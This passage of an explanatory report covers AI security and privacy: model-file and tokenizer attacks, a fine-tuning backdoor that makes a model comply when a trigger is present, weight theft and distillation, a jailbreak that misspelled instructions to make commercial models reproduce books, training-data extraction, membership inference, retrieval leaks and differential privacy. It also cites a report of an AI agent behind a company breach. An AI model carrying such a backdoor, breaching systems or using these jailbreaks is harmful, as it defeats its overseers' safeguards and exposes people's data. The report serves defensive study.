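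Newer formats such as Safetensors store only data, but Pickle remains in use. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular repositories created over the previous year on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. It found Pickle files in 9.3% of them, including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

A company that needs a Pickle file can use a loader that allows only approved operations, or scan the file first. But one restricted loader refused 51 of 252 harmless models, and PickleScan, the scanner Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706. Some malicious files also got past existing scanners. Qin and colleagues' scanner caught all 92 malicious files in their tests and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. However, they assembled the test files themselves, and an attacker who studies the scanner may find a way around it.

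A safe format can't stop a backdoor in the weights, because backdoored weights are also just numbers. It also doesn't protect the other files that come with a model. The security company Aviatrix describes an attack on the tokenizer file, which is used to convert between text and tokens. An attacker who alters this file can redirect web addresses in the output of a locally run model, even if the weights are in a safe format.

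Signing helps users detect tampered downloads. The publisher computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key, and the user's software checks that the file still matches. This catches any change made after signing, but not poisoning that happened before it. Users also have to know whose signature to expect, because an impostor can sign files with their own key. PCrisk's *Hugging Face Pushed Infostealer Via Fake OpenAI Repository* describes a malicious repository that impersonated an OpenAI project in May 2026. Hugging Face had an intrusion that July, although Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that the company had seen no evidence of tampering with public models.

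Provenance records list where a model came from, including its training data, the software used and any earlier model it builds on. If the retailer learns that someone poisoned a dataset, it can use these records to find which of its models are affected. But the records help only if staff keep them complete and accurate, and even an accurate entry for "Common Crawl" covers billions of pages without identifying the poisoned ones.

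Data for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model, needs its own checks. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a model to refuse harmful requests but comply when a trigger followed them. The attack's success depended much more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000, so adding clean data is a poor defence.

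Training on past support conversations is a risk for the retailer because any customer can write to support. But a customer controls only one side of the conversation, whereas Souly and colleagues wrote both the requests and the answers. A contractor who writes or edits example conversations would have a better opportunity to corrupt the model. The retailer could record who supplied each example and limit how many each person can contribute, although several people working together could evade the limit.

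### Calculating weights from a model's answers

A thief can copy a model's weights, calculate some of them from its answers, or train another model to imitate it. Extracting training data is a different attack, which reveals what the model learned from rather than how to reproduce it.

In 2024, Carlini and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that outsiders could calculate some of a commercial model's weights. The last layer of a language model computes

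z = W h

where h is a list of *d* numbers representing the text so far, W is a table of weights, and z contains a score for every token in the vocabulary. A model might produce 50,000 scores from only 2,048 numbers. However many queries an attacker makes, the lists of scores can then vary in only 2,048 independent ways. By collecting a few thousand lists and counting those ways, the attacker learns *d*. The same lists reveal W, apart from an unknown change of coordinates.

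Carlini and colleagues recovered this layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20. The service didn't return every score, so they worked out the missing ones using a feature that let customers make chosen tokens more or less likely. OpenAI and Google changed their services in response. The attack stole actual parameters, but one layer isn't enough to run the model, and the method doesn't recover the layers beneath it.

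### Training a rival on a model's answers

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor can do the same by buying access to a model and collecting its answers, although most AI companies' terms forbid this.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale. According to Anthropic, they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models:

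| Company | Exchanges | Some of the abilities targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, and grading other models' answers |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Tool use, coding and computer vision |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents |

Some prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer step by step, which makes better training material than the answer alone. Anthropic also says that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

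Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies through internet addresses, payment patterns and request details, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It has not published this evidence, so outsiders can't check it, and its post includes no reply from the companies. Anthropic has an interest in the outcome because it competes with all three and uses the case to argue for limits on chip exports to China. Lichtenberg (2026) places the accusation within a long debate over what separates fraud from standard industry practice. The number of exchanges doesn't show how much the rival models improved. Anthropic says the companies' progress depends "in significant part" on American models but gives no measurement.

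Distillation is hard to stop because each request can look normal. The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could reach, so a limit on each account would have done little. Anthropic says it looks for patterns across accounts, such as thousands of similar prompts aimed at one ability. It has also tightened identity checks and shares technical warning signs with other companies. But the resellers that supply such accounts mix this traffic with ordinary customers' requests and replace accounts as Anthropic bans them. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once.

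The retailer faces a smaller version of the problem. Someone who submits enough photos to its damage classifier could use the classifier's decisions to train a substitute model, then practise attacks on the substitute.

### Security levels for model weights

A thief who copies the weights has the complete model and doesn't need to train it further. The US research organisation RAND (2024) cites estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $78 million to train but less than half a cent per thousand tokens to run. The developer can't monitor how the stolen copy is used or withdraw it.

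RAND interviewed 32 experts and identified 38 ways to steal weights. Only five are specific to AI. The rest include stolen passwords, unpatched software, bribery and armed break-ins. RAND then defined five security levels according to the attackers that each should stop:

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy opportunities |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
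| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-level attackers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

The levels are cumulative, and even the highest, SL5, does not guarantee protection. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* describes it as security that "could plausibly thwart" the most capable states. RAND's experts agreed more about what weaker attackers can do than about what states can do, since state operations often stay secret, so the basis for the SL4 and SL5 requirements is less certain.

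Nevo, who led the RAND study, argued in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* in 2025 that companies were not planning for such attackers. Google DeepMind's plan at the time called for only SL2, even for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. Nevo thinks that competition discourages companies from spending more on security and wants the US government to help develop SL5 protection. Nevo also thinks that no existing data centre could both make full use of the most advanced models and defend them against a determined state.

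### Keeping the weights in

The first step is to reduce the number of copies of the weights and the number of people who can read them. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, noted that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own laptops. Most employees need to run a model and see its answers, which they can do through an interface that never gives them the weights. RAND calls these interfaces copy-resistant.

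Encryption protects weights in storage and in transit between machines, but a chip normally has to decrypt them to do calculations. Someone who controls the machine could copy them at that point. Confidential computing keeps the decrypted weights inside a protected part of the hardware. A separate system releases the decryption key only after checking a signed report from the chip showing that it is running approved software. This can keep out a dishonest administrator, but it doesn't help if the approved software has a flaw. A skilled attacker with physical access may also learn secrets from the chip's timing or power use.

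Developers can also limit how much data leaves the data centre. The weights of the largest models take up terabytes, while a typical answer takes up a few kilobytes. A service that sends out a million two-kilobyte answers a day could work within a limit of two gigabytes a day. A thief using the whole allowance would need 500 days to remove one terabyte of weights, or 125 days if the weights were rounded to a quarter of their size. The limit is much less useful for a service that sends a billion answers a day, since it would have to allow two terabytes. Engineers would then need a separate limit for each machine, and checks that the outgoing data is the model's answers.

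RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk. Companies can screen people before giving them access, record what they do, and require two people to approve any export of weights or change to the security controls.

Insiders can also take ideas. An OpenAI engineer is charged with secretly installing a recording device in a conference room, which officials called an effort to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The news site Ifeng reported in November 2026 that the engineer had pleaded not guilty. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* explains that research know-how is harder to contain than weights because a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal it. Limits on outgoing data can't prevent such leaks. A company can restrict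 who attends a meeting or reads a design document, but its researchers will then find it harder to learn from one another.

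## How does an AI system reveal private data?

An AI system can reveal private data in two ways. The model may have memorised the data in its weights during training, or the surrounding software may expose data that it passes to the model or stores alongside it to the wrong person. If the retailer fine-tuned its assistant on old support conversations, a customer's address could be in the weights. The address is certainly in the order records that the assistant searches. Most research concerns the weights, but records like these are probably the bigger worry for a company that buys its model.

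### Why models memorise

A model can often get better at predicting the next token by learning general patterns. For example, thousands of support emails contain the words "thank you for your order", and a model can learn the phrase without storing any one of those emails. But no general pattern predicts the last six digits of a phone number, so to predict them the model has to store some trace of that particular number.

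Training on a document once leaves only a faint trace in a model, and later training weakens it. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) measured this in OLMo 2 1B, an open model with one billion parameters. The researchers repeated an official stage of its training, replacing a small part of the data with 7,814 documents of their own. By the end of the stage, the documents inserted earliest kept at most 21% of their peak effect on the model. When the researchers inserted a paper multiple times, up to 32, the effect grew almost in proportion to the number of copies.

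### The standard extraction test

To test for memorisation, researchers usually take 100 consecutive tokens from the training data, give the model the first 50 (the prefix), and check whether it produces the next 50 (the suffix) word for word. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain in *Extracting books from production language models* that a model is extraordinarily unlikely to reproduce 50 tokens, or about 38 words, exactly unless it has memorised them.

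Models normally choose their tokens partly at random, so one attempt can miss a passage that the next would produce. A newer version of the test therefore estimates *q*, the chance of getting the exact suffix in one attempt. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, give the number of attempts *n* needed for a chance *p* of at least one success:

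n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

This rearranges the formula for repeated prompt injections. For a 90% chance of success, an attacker needs 230 attempts if *q* is 1%, and about 230,000 if *q* is one in 100,000.

Passing the test is good evidence of memorisation, but failing it doesn't show that the passage is absent, because commercial chatbots tend to reply to a prefix instead of continuing it. The wording of the prefix also matters, more than its language does. In *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) translated English passages that led up to an email address, phone number or Twitter handle into four other languages. The models still produced some of the original details, and those with better multilingual ability produced a larger share. Paraphrasing the passage sharply reduced the leaks, even in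 English.

The type of model may also affect how much private data leaks. Luo and colleagues tested diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens over several passes instead of writing from left to right. In matched tests, the diffusion models leaked much less personal data than ordinary language models.

### Addresses from a blank email

Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, found that an attacker can extract personal data from a model without already having part of the training text, as the standard test assumes they do. They studied seven older models whose training data included emails from the US energy company Enron that regulators had made public during an investigation. They gave one of the models, GPT-J-6B, 5,000 prompts, each an email header with the sender, recipient and subject left blank. Averaged over three runs, the replies contained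 374 different email addresses from the Enron emails. Prompts taken from the openings of real Enron emails produced only slightly more, 413. A blank header probably works because it looks like the start of the emails in the training data.

The researchers checked every address against the training data, because models readily invent plausible ones. GPT-J-6B wrote 4,963 strings that looked like email addresses, of which 7.5% were real. With a different set of prompts, the smaller GPT-Neo-1.3B wrote 1,632, of which 27 were real. An earlier study of GPT-Neo-1.3B reported 245 addresses without this check. A model may also guess a real address rather than recall it, since many companies use a pattern such as first.last@enron.com, but either way it exposes the person's contact details.

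Larger models leaked more. Four Pythia models were trained on the same data in the same order, so they can be compared fairly. With blank headers, the number of real addresses per run rose from 1 at 70 million parameters to 6 at 160 million, 88 at 410 million and 263 at 1.4 billion.

Repetition had a large effect as well, but only above a certain level. This table combines the results from all seven models and every type of prompt:

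| Times an address appears in the training data | Number of addresses | Share recovered at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,806 | 0.2% |
| 2–3 | 23,173 | 0.3% |
| 4–5 | 15,864 | 0.3% |
| 6–13 | 28,192 | 0.7% |
| 14–49 | 13,232 | 2.5% |
| 50 or more | 4,422 | 26.9% |

An address in an email signature can easily appear 50 times in the training data, because every reply quotes it again. Someone whose address appears once is fairly safe from an attacker who prompts the model with blank email headers and reads the output.

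An attacker who already has part of a document is more dangerous. Maricato (2026), in *Leak It*, took 500 documents from the training data of Pythia-6.9B, each containing an email address or phone number, and gave the model the text immediately before it. Within 32 attempts, the model reproduced the exact address or number for 83 documents (16.6%). Maricato excluded any that the model also produced after unrelated text, to avoid counting common addresses that it writes everywhere. The rate was 35.8% for documents containing code or configuration files and 12.1% for ordinary prose.

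### Books from commercial models

None of those models had much training in refusing requests. In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tested four commercial models that did, using books instead of personal data. They gave each model the opening words of a book, asked it to continue exactly as in the original, and then kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers randomly misspelled words and changed capitals in the instruction until one version worked.

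The researchers counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. These are their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Share of book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
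| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Each row of the table describes one run, with settings the researchers chose to suit that model, so the table doesn't rank the models. The GPT-4.1 run ended with a refusal at the end of the first chapter, so the model's weights may contain much more of the book.

Harry Potter is also an extreme case. Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract 11 books still in copyright, and most runs recovered 10% or less of the text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced more than 94% of four books, two of them out of copyright. As a check, the researchers tried a novel published after all four models had finished training, and every model failed to continue it.

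Many copies of famous books are online, so these results are a poor guide to how much of a single support email a model would reproduce. They do show that refusals and output filters did not reliably stop the models from reproducing memorised text. All four models now have successors, and these figures may not apply to the newer models.

### Harmless training, more leaks

Further training can make data from a model's earlier training easier to extract, even if the new training data doesn't contain it. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) tested this in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and training favours those that earn a higher reward. They used 1,052 short factual questions with answers from Wikipedia and rewarded the model for including the correct answer. None of the questions involved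 email addresses.

Before and after this training, the researchers gave each model the names of 200 Enron employees and asked for their addresses, allowing ten attempts. They left out any address that someone could work out from the employee's name. They also asked the models to list the Enron addresses they knew.

| Model | Addresses recovered from names, of 200 | Real addresses listed freely |
|---|---|---|
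| Qwen3-8B | 1 → 10 | 0 → 16 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 10 → 27 | 5 → 65 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 31 → 74 | 50 → 83 |

The researchers also asked about 100 fictional employees with made-up addresses, and the models produced none of those addresses. About 82% of the addresses that DeepSeek-V3.1 listed were real, both before and after training. These results show that the models weren't just guessing more freely. Most likely, the real addresses were already in the weights, and training the models to recall obscure facts made those addresses easier to retrieve.

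A developer running ordinary checks could easily have missed the change. Scores on a general knowledge test showed no clear decline, though the test had only 60 questions, too few to detect a drop of a few points. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused exactly as often as before. The other two models refused about five percentage points less often, which may explain part of their increase.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Zhang and Mireshghallah reported each model at the point in training where it recalled the most addresses, which tends to make the effect look larger. They tested only one kind of personal data, from one company. The three models also differ in much more than size, so the larger increase in the larger models could have another cause. The training questions were closer to personal data than the title suggests. The researchers describe them as free of it, but their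 example asks for a named person's birthday.

### Membership inference

An attacker may want to know only whether a record was in the training data, which can itself be sensitive. If a hospital trains a model only on patients with one disease, anyone who can show that a neighbour's record was in the data learns the neighbour's diagnosis.

Membership inference relies on the loss, which is low when a model finds a text likely. Training on a record lowers its loss, but a polite two-line email has a low loss under almost any model. The attacker needs to know what the loss would have been if the model had never trained on the record. The strongest attacks estimate this by training other models:

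1. Train many reference models on data similar to the target model's, including the record in about half of them.
2. Measure the record's loss under each one, which gives one group of losses with the record and another without it.
3. Measure the record's loss under the target model and calculate which group it fits better.
4. Call the record a member if the evidence passes a chosen threshold.

Suppose a model's loss on a record averages 2.9 when the record is left out of training and 2.7 when it is included. If the target model's loss is 2.7, that suggests the record was in its training data, but the evidence is weak if the loss typically varies by 0.3 from one training run to the next.

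Even a test that rarely flags non-members (records outside the training data) can be wrong about most of the records it flags. For example, a test might flag 5% of members and 1% of non-members. If an attacker tries it on 10,000 records and half are members, it flags 250 members and 50 non-members, so about 83% of the flags are correct. If only 1% of the records are members, it flags 5 members and 99 non-members, so about 5% are correct. An attacker with a long list of strangers' names, few of whom were in the training data, therefore learns very little about any of them.

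Membership inference attacks, which try to tell whether a record was in a model's training data, are fairly weak against language models. In *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models with up to a billion parameters. They measured success by AUC, the chance that an attack scores a random training record above a random record that wasn't used in training. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. With normal training, in which a model sees each text once, the AUC stayed below 0.7. It reached 0.797 for a model trained on the same data ten times. Many decisions about individual records depended so much on the randomness of training that they were no better than coin flips.

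Recovering a record's contents is also much harder than identifying it as part of the training data. In one experiment, 713 of the 1,000 records that the attack rated most likely to be in the training data were in it, but Hayes and colleagues couldn't practically extract any of them. The easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

Banaei and colleagues gave their attacker an even bigger advantage that no real attacker would have: a reference model trained on the same data in the same order, except for the inserted documents. With one threshold for all kinds of document, their main attack identified 3.8% of members while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members, which is close to the example above. A refined score with a separate threshold for each kind identified 31.4%. The main attack identified most members only once a document had appeared between four and eight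 times.

The evidence is much stronger when someone can combine many documents. With 13 pairs, each made up of an inserted document and a similar one left out, Banaei and colleagues had an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the collection. A publisher with thousands of articles would therefore find it easier to show that a model used them than a customer with one email would.

### The dispute over flawed tests

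Some earlier studies reported much more successful attacks, with AUCs of around 0.8. Many of these studies chose their members and non-members by date. One popular test used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after 2023 as non-members. An attack could do well on this test by using the events discussed in an article to tell whether it was old or new, without revealing anything about the model.

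*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) demonstrated the problem by using classifiers that read the texts but never queried the model. These classifiers beat the best reported attacks on eight published datasets. *SoK* (2024), a review of the field, found similar differences between members and non-members in six datasets.

*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a fairer test. Developers shuffle the training data beforehand, so the text a model is trained on just before a saved checkpoint should resemble the text it is trained on afterwards. The researchers tested the checkpoint, using the earlier text as members and the later text as non-members. Classifiers without access to the model did no better than chance, as they should on a fair test. The six published attacks, tested on Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters,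 also did no better than chance, at least by AUC. These attacks don't use large sets of reference models, which would have cost too much to train, so the result is compatible with the modest success of Hayes and colleagues.

*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) suggests two reasons for such poor results. A single pass through an enormous dataset may leave little trace of any one text in the model. Texts inside and outside the training data also share many phrases, which makes them hard to tell apart. If a model trained on a hundred emails nearly identical to yours, it isn't obvious whether a test should count yours as part of the training data.

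*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) goes further, arguing that to accuse a developer convincingly, a writer would have to show that the test rarely flags texts the model was not trained on. That requires a sample of comparable texts from outside the training data, and usually nobody can collect one after the fact. A writer who plans ahead can get round this by using randomness, and *SoK* recommends random, unique sequences for testing attacks. The writer could generate 1,000 random strings, publish one in an article and keep the other 999 secret. If a model later gives the published string the lowest loss, there was only a one in 1,000 chance of that happening by coincidence.

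People's data can still be at risk when membership results are weak. Average scores in Maricato's study showed almost no sign of membership, yet the same model reproduced an exact address or phone number from one document in six. A long, exact passage is also much better evidence than a score that a document was in the training data, because there is hardly any other explanation for it.

### Model inversion and attribute inference

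In model inversion, an attacker uses a model's outputs to reconstruct what its training data looked like. Suppose a face recognition model scores how closely an image matches each employee. The attacker can start with a blank image and keep adjusting it to raise one employee's score. The result may resemble that person, but it can blend several training photos and may not match any of them.

Attribute inference means working out something about a person that they haven't stated, and it doesn't require the model to have memorised anything about them. Makhlouf and colleagues give the example of someone who complains online about traffic near the "Industrial Area roundabout", mentions the price of karak tea, and remembers coming home from school to watch the 2010 Asian Games. A model could guess that this person lives in Qatar and is around 30. In tests on 525 synthetic conversations, larger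 models in the same family generally made better guesses. Deleting the person's records from the training data wouldn't prevent this, because the clues are in the text that the attacker supplies.

### Retrieval that ignores access rights

The second route does not depend on memorisation and often does not require an attack. Suppose the retailer gives all its staff an assistant that answers questions from company documents. An engineer sets up a program that reads every shared folder, splits the files into passages and copies them into a search index. The program runs with an administrator's permissions because it has to read everything. The index stores the text of each passage but not who may open the original file.

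A warehouse worker then asks how sick leave works. The search returns the passages closest in meaning to the question, including the leave policy and a manager's note about a colleague's illness. The software adds both to the model's input, and the model uses the colleague as an example in its answer. The file system would have blocked the worker from opening the note directly. The worker has done nothing wrong, and the model has worked as designed by answering from the passages it received.

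An instruction in the system prompt to keep medical details private wouldn't reliably prevent this, because the model might not follow it. The software has to check the worker's permissions before the passage reaches the model. Even then, the check may use an old copy of the permissions. If the manager restricts or deletes the note on Monday but the index doesn't update until Friday, the assistant can reveal the note until then. The original permissions may also have been too broad. A salary spreadsheet that everyone could open may have gone unread for years because nobody knew where it was, but an assistant can find it in seconds.

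The customer assistant can also reveal private data if it looks up orders through an account that can read all of them and the software doesn't check who is asking. A customer who mistypes an order number may then receive a stranger's address. Meta's support tool lacked a similar check. An attacker could exploit the assistant's excessive access, including through prompt injection.

An attacker can also test whether a document is in a retrieval system. In one attack that Makhlouf and colleagues studied, the attacker already has a document, sends part of it as a question, and checks how closely the answer matches the rest. The AUC ranged from 0.577 to 0.895 across four collections of questions and answers. The higher figures are well above what Hayes and colleagues achieved against the weights of normally trained models, probably because a retrieval system gives the model the document itself,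 so the model doesn't have to rely on what it retained from training. However, the collections were public and the models small. The same basic setup also scored from 0.62 to 0.69 in different experiments, so only the large differences mean much.

### Memory, logs and shared conversations

Some assistants save notes about a user and add them to later conversations. If the retailer attaches these notes to a household account, one person may ask for gift ideas and learn what their partner has been shopping for. If a bug attaches them to the wrong account, a stranger will see them. The retailer could also store the answers to common questions to save money. If it stores the answer to "Where is my parcel?" without recording whose parcel it was, the next customer to ask may receive the first customer's delivery details.

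Logs contain whatever people type, including passwords and medical details that nobody asked for, and any records that the tools returned. Engineers need the logs to investigate faults and attacks, and support staff and outside contractors may also have access. Logs can outlast the original data. If a customer closes their account and the retailer deletes its order records, the customer's address may remain in a transcript from two years earlier. Badly secured storage can expose all of this at once, as happened at 302.ai.

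Users who share a conversation may not realise that it contains private data. A customer who wants to show a friend the assistant's advice on shoe sizes might create a link to the chat, forgetting that it begins with their name and address. Anyone who receives the link can forward it, and if the page is public, a search engine may list it.

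## How do privacy engineers limit what a system can reveal?

Privacy engineers can change the data before training, the algorithm during training, the finished model, or the software around it. Earlier measures tend to be more reliable, because a model can't memorise a record it wasn't trained on.

### Before training

Suppose the retailer wants to fine-tune its assistant on support conversations so that it explains the returns policy as well as the best staff do. The model needs the explanations, but not the customers' names, phone numbers or card details. It may also learn as much from 5,000 good conversations as from two million. Checking what data the model needs before anyone copies it is probably the easiest step a privacy engineer can take.

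The next step is to remove duplicates, since models memorise repeated text most easily. Software can compute a fingerprint of every document and keep one document per fingerprint. This would miss a phone number in a signature repeated across hundreds of otherwise different emails, so engineers also look for repeated passages and near-copies. Removing duplicates helps less if training goes over the same small dataset many times, as fine-tuning often does.

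Scrubbing means finding identifiers and deleting them or replacing them with placeholders. Simple patterns find most card numbers and email addresses, but finding names and street addresses usually requires a trained model. A scrubber that finds 99% of 200,000 phone numbers leaves 2,000 behind. It might also miss an email address written as "jane at example dot com", or delete "May" from a delivery date because May is also a name.

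Scrubbing also leaves the surrounding text, which can be enough to identify someone. If the scrubber removes a baker's name and address from an email but keeps the story of the flood at the only bakery on the harbour, anyone in town can tell who wrote it. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (Segal, Elovici and Shabtai, 2026) cites earlier research in which attackers used context to reconstruct deleted details with high accuracy.

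Personal data is also common in web text that has only had ordinary quality filtering. In *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout*, Ha, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) found birthdays, email addresses and home addresses in C4, a filtered web collection that many developers use. They also asked Llama 3.2 about 28 public figures, and it gave a precise birthday every time. Famous people's birthdays are widely published online, so this result is weak evidence of what a model would reveal about ordinary customers.

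### Differential privacy

Unlike these measures, differential privacy guarantees a limit on how much any one record can change the result of training, whatever the record contains.

Let M be a training method that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one contains an extra record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

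Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

In words, adding or removing one record can multiply the chance of any outcome by at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ (delta). An outcome might be "the finished model outputs this customer's address". This ε, the privacy budget, is unrelated to the ε that measured changes to an image. When ε is 0, e^ε is 1, so apart from δ the record makes no difference and the model can't learn anything from it. Useful training needs a larger ε.

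### How DP-SGD works

The standard way to train a neural network with differential privacy is DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, set out the algorithm. Each update to the weights takes five steps:

1. Choose a batch at random, giving every record the same small chance of entering it.
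2. Compute a separate gradient for each record in the batch. Ordinary training needs only the average.
3. Clip each gradient. If its length is more than a fixed limit C, shrink it to C without changing its direction.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise from a bell curve with standard deviation σ × C to every number in the total, and divide by the expected batch size.
5. Use the result to adjust the weights, and add this step's privacy loss to a running account.

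Clipping matters most for unusual records. An email about a rare illness might have a gradient 20 times as long as a typical one, and without clipping it would change the model's weights much more. The noise added afterwards hides the influence that remains. Clipping alone wouldn't be enough, because an attacker who knew all the other records could subtract their contributions and see what was left.

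The account in step 5 determines the ε for the whole run. Engineers can justify a figure much lower than the sum of every step's worst case, which would be enormous over a long run. They can do this because the attacker doesn't know which batches contained a given record, and because the steps are very unlikely to all leak the maximum.

Privacy accounting also has to cover accidents such as server crashes. If a server repeats a step with new noise after a crash, anyone who sees both results can average them and remove some of the noise. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that prevents this by never restarting from a point before the last result it released.

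### What epsilon buys

The definition also limits membership inference. Let S be the set of models for which an attack answers yes, meaning that the record was in the training data. If the record was in the data, the chance of a yes is the attack's true-positive rate. If it wasn't, the chance of a yes is the false-positive rate. Putting these into the definition gives

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

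Suppose the attacker accepts a false-positive rate of 1%, and δ is small enough to ignore:

| ε | e^ε | Highest possible true-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.72 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 7.4% |
| 4 | 54.6 | 54.6% |
| 8 | 2,981 | No useful limit |

At ε = 8, the formula limits the true-positive rate to 2,981%, which has no effect because the rate can't exceed 100% anyway. Applying the definition to the attack's "no" answers gives a second limit, but at this ε it still allows a true-positive rate of 99.97%.

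These limits hold even for an attacker who knows every other record and exactly how the developer trained the model. Real attackers know less, and Hayes and colleagues' attacks had only modest success even against language models trained without differential privacy. An attack may therefore still fail when ε is too large for the mathematics to rule out its success.

The same inequality limits extraction, where a larger ε can still be useful. An attacker who guesses a random ten-digit account number has a one in ten billion chance of being right. If the number appears in one protected record, ε = 8 limits the attacker's chance of extracting it to at most about one in three million, plus δ. The same ε gives almost no protection against an attacker who only wants to know whether the record was in the data.

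### The unit of protection

An ε means little until the developer defines a record, which could be a message, a fixed length of text, or everything a person has ever written. If the retailer protects each support message separately, a customer who sent 40 messages has much weaker protection than one who sent a single message. In the simplest case, where δ = 0, an ε for one record becomes kε for a group of k records. Three messages at ε = 2 therefore have a combined ε of 6, which is already beyond the table's useful range.

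User-level protection treats all of a customer's messages as one unit. Most customers would expect this, but it usually needs more noise, or a limit on how many messages each person contributes. It also requires the developer to know who wrote what, which is often impossible with web text.

Even user-level protection doesn't cover facts that many people repeat. If 200 colleagues mention in their own messages that Dana is on sick leave, the model can learn about it from those messages even if Dana's are removed. The method is designed to let a model learn what many records have in common, and it provides no way to separate private facts from harmless ones.

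### VaultGemma

Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters, from scratch with DP-SGD and published the weights in September 2025. The technical report *VaultGemma* (2025) gives an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about one in nine billion. This guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together, so a sequence doesn't correspond to a person or even to a document.

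Google also repeated some documents in the training data up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate unit. As a result, according to Sinha and McKenna (2025) in *VaultGemma*, the model essentially doesn't learn a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but it can generally provide a fact that occurs in many.

This method needs a lot of data to hide one record. In the training run, each batch contained about 518,000 sequences on average, drawn from a dataset of 13 trillion tokens, or nearly 13 billion sequences. A given sequence therefore had roughly one chance in 25,000 of entering each batch and was used about four times in 100,000 steps. Sinha and McKenna advise developers to train a much smaller model with much larger batches than they would without differential privacy, because large batches reduce the effect of the noise.

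These are some of the scores that Google reports:

| Model | ARC-Easy (school science) | HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | TriviaQA (factual questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 51.8 | 39.1 | 11.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B, without differential privacy | 71.3 | 61.0 | 39.8 |
| GPT-2 1.5B, from 2019 | 51.1 | 47.9 | 6.0 |

Google describes VaultGemma as comparable to non-private models from about five years earlier. The largest loss is in factual knowledge, which makes sense because many facts appear in only a few documents. Differential privacy probably doesn't account for the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because VaultGemma followed the older Gemma 2 recipe.

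No larger language model trained from scratch with differential privacy seems to have appeared since. A study from September 2026 still used VaultGemma to represent such models. Ha and colleagues think mainstream developers are unlikely to adopt the method soon.

### Does VaultGemma memorise anything?

Google ran the standard extraction test on VaultGemma with about a million training passages and found no memorisation, even when it counted outputs that differed slightly from the original passage. All the earlier Gemma models had memorised a detectable amount.

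Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, then ran a harder test with 14,460 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of training text. Each passage's opening has only one continuation in the Pile. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of the passages exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B and 10.7% for Llama 3.2 1B. One of the passages was a long string of random-looking characters, which a model could hardly have guessed.

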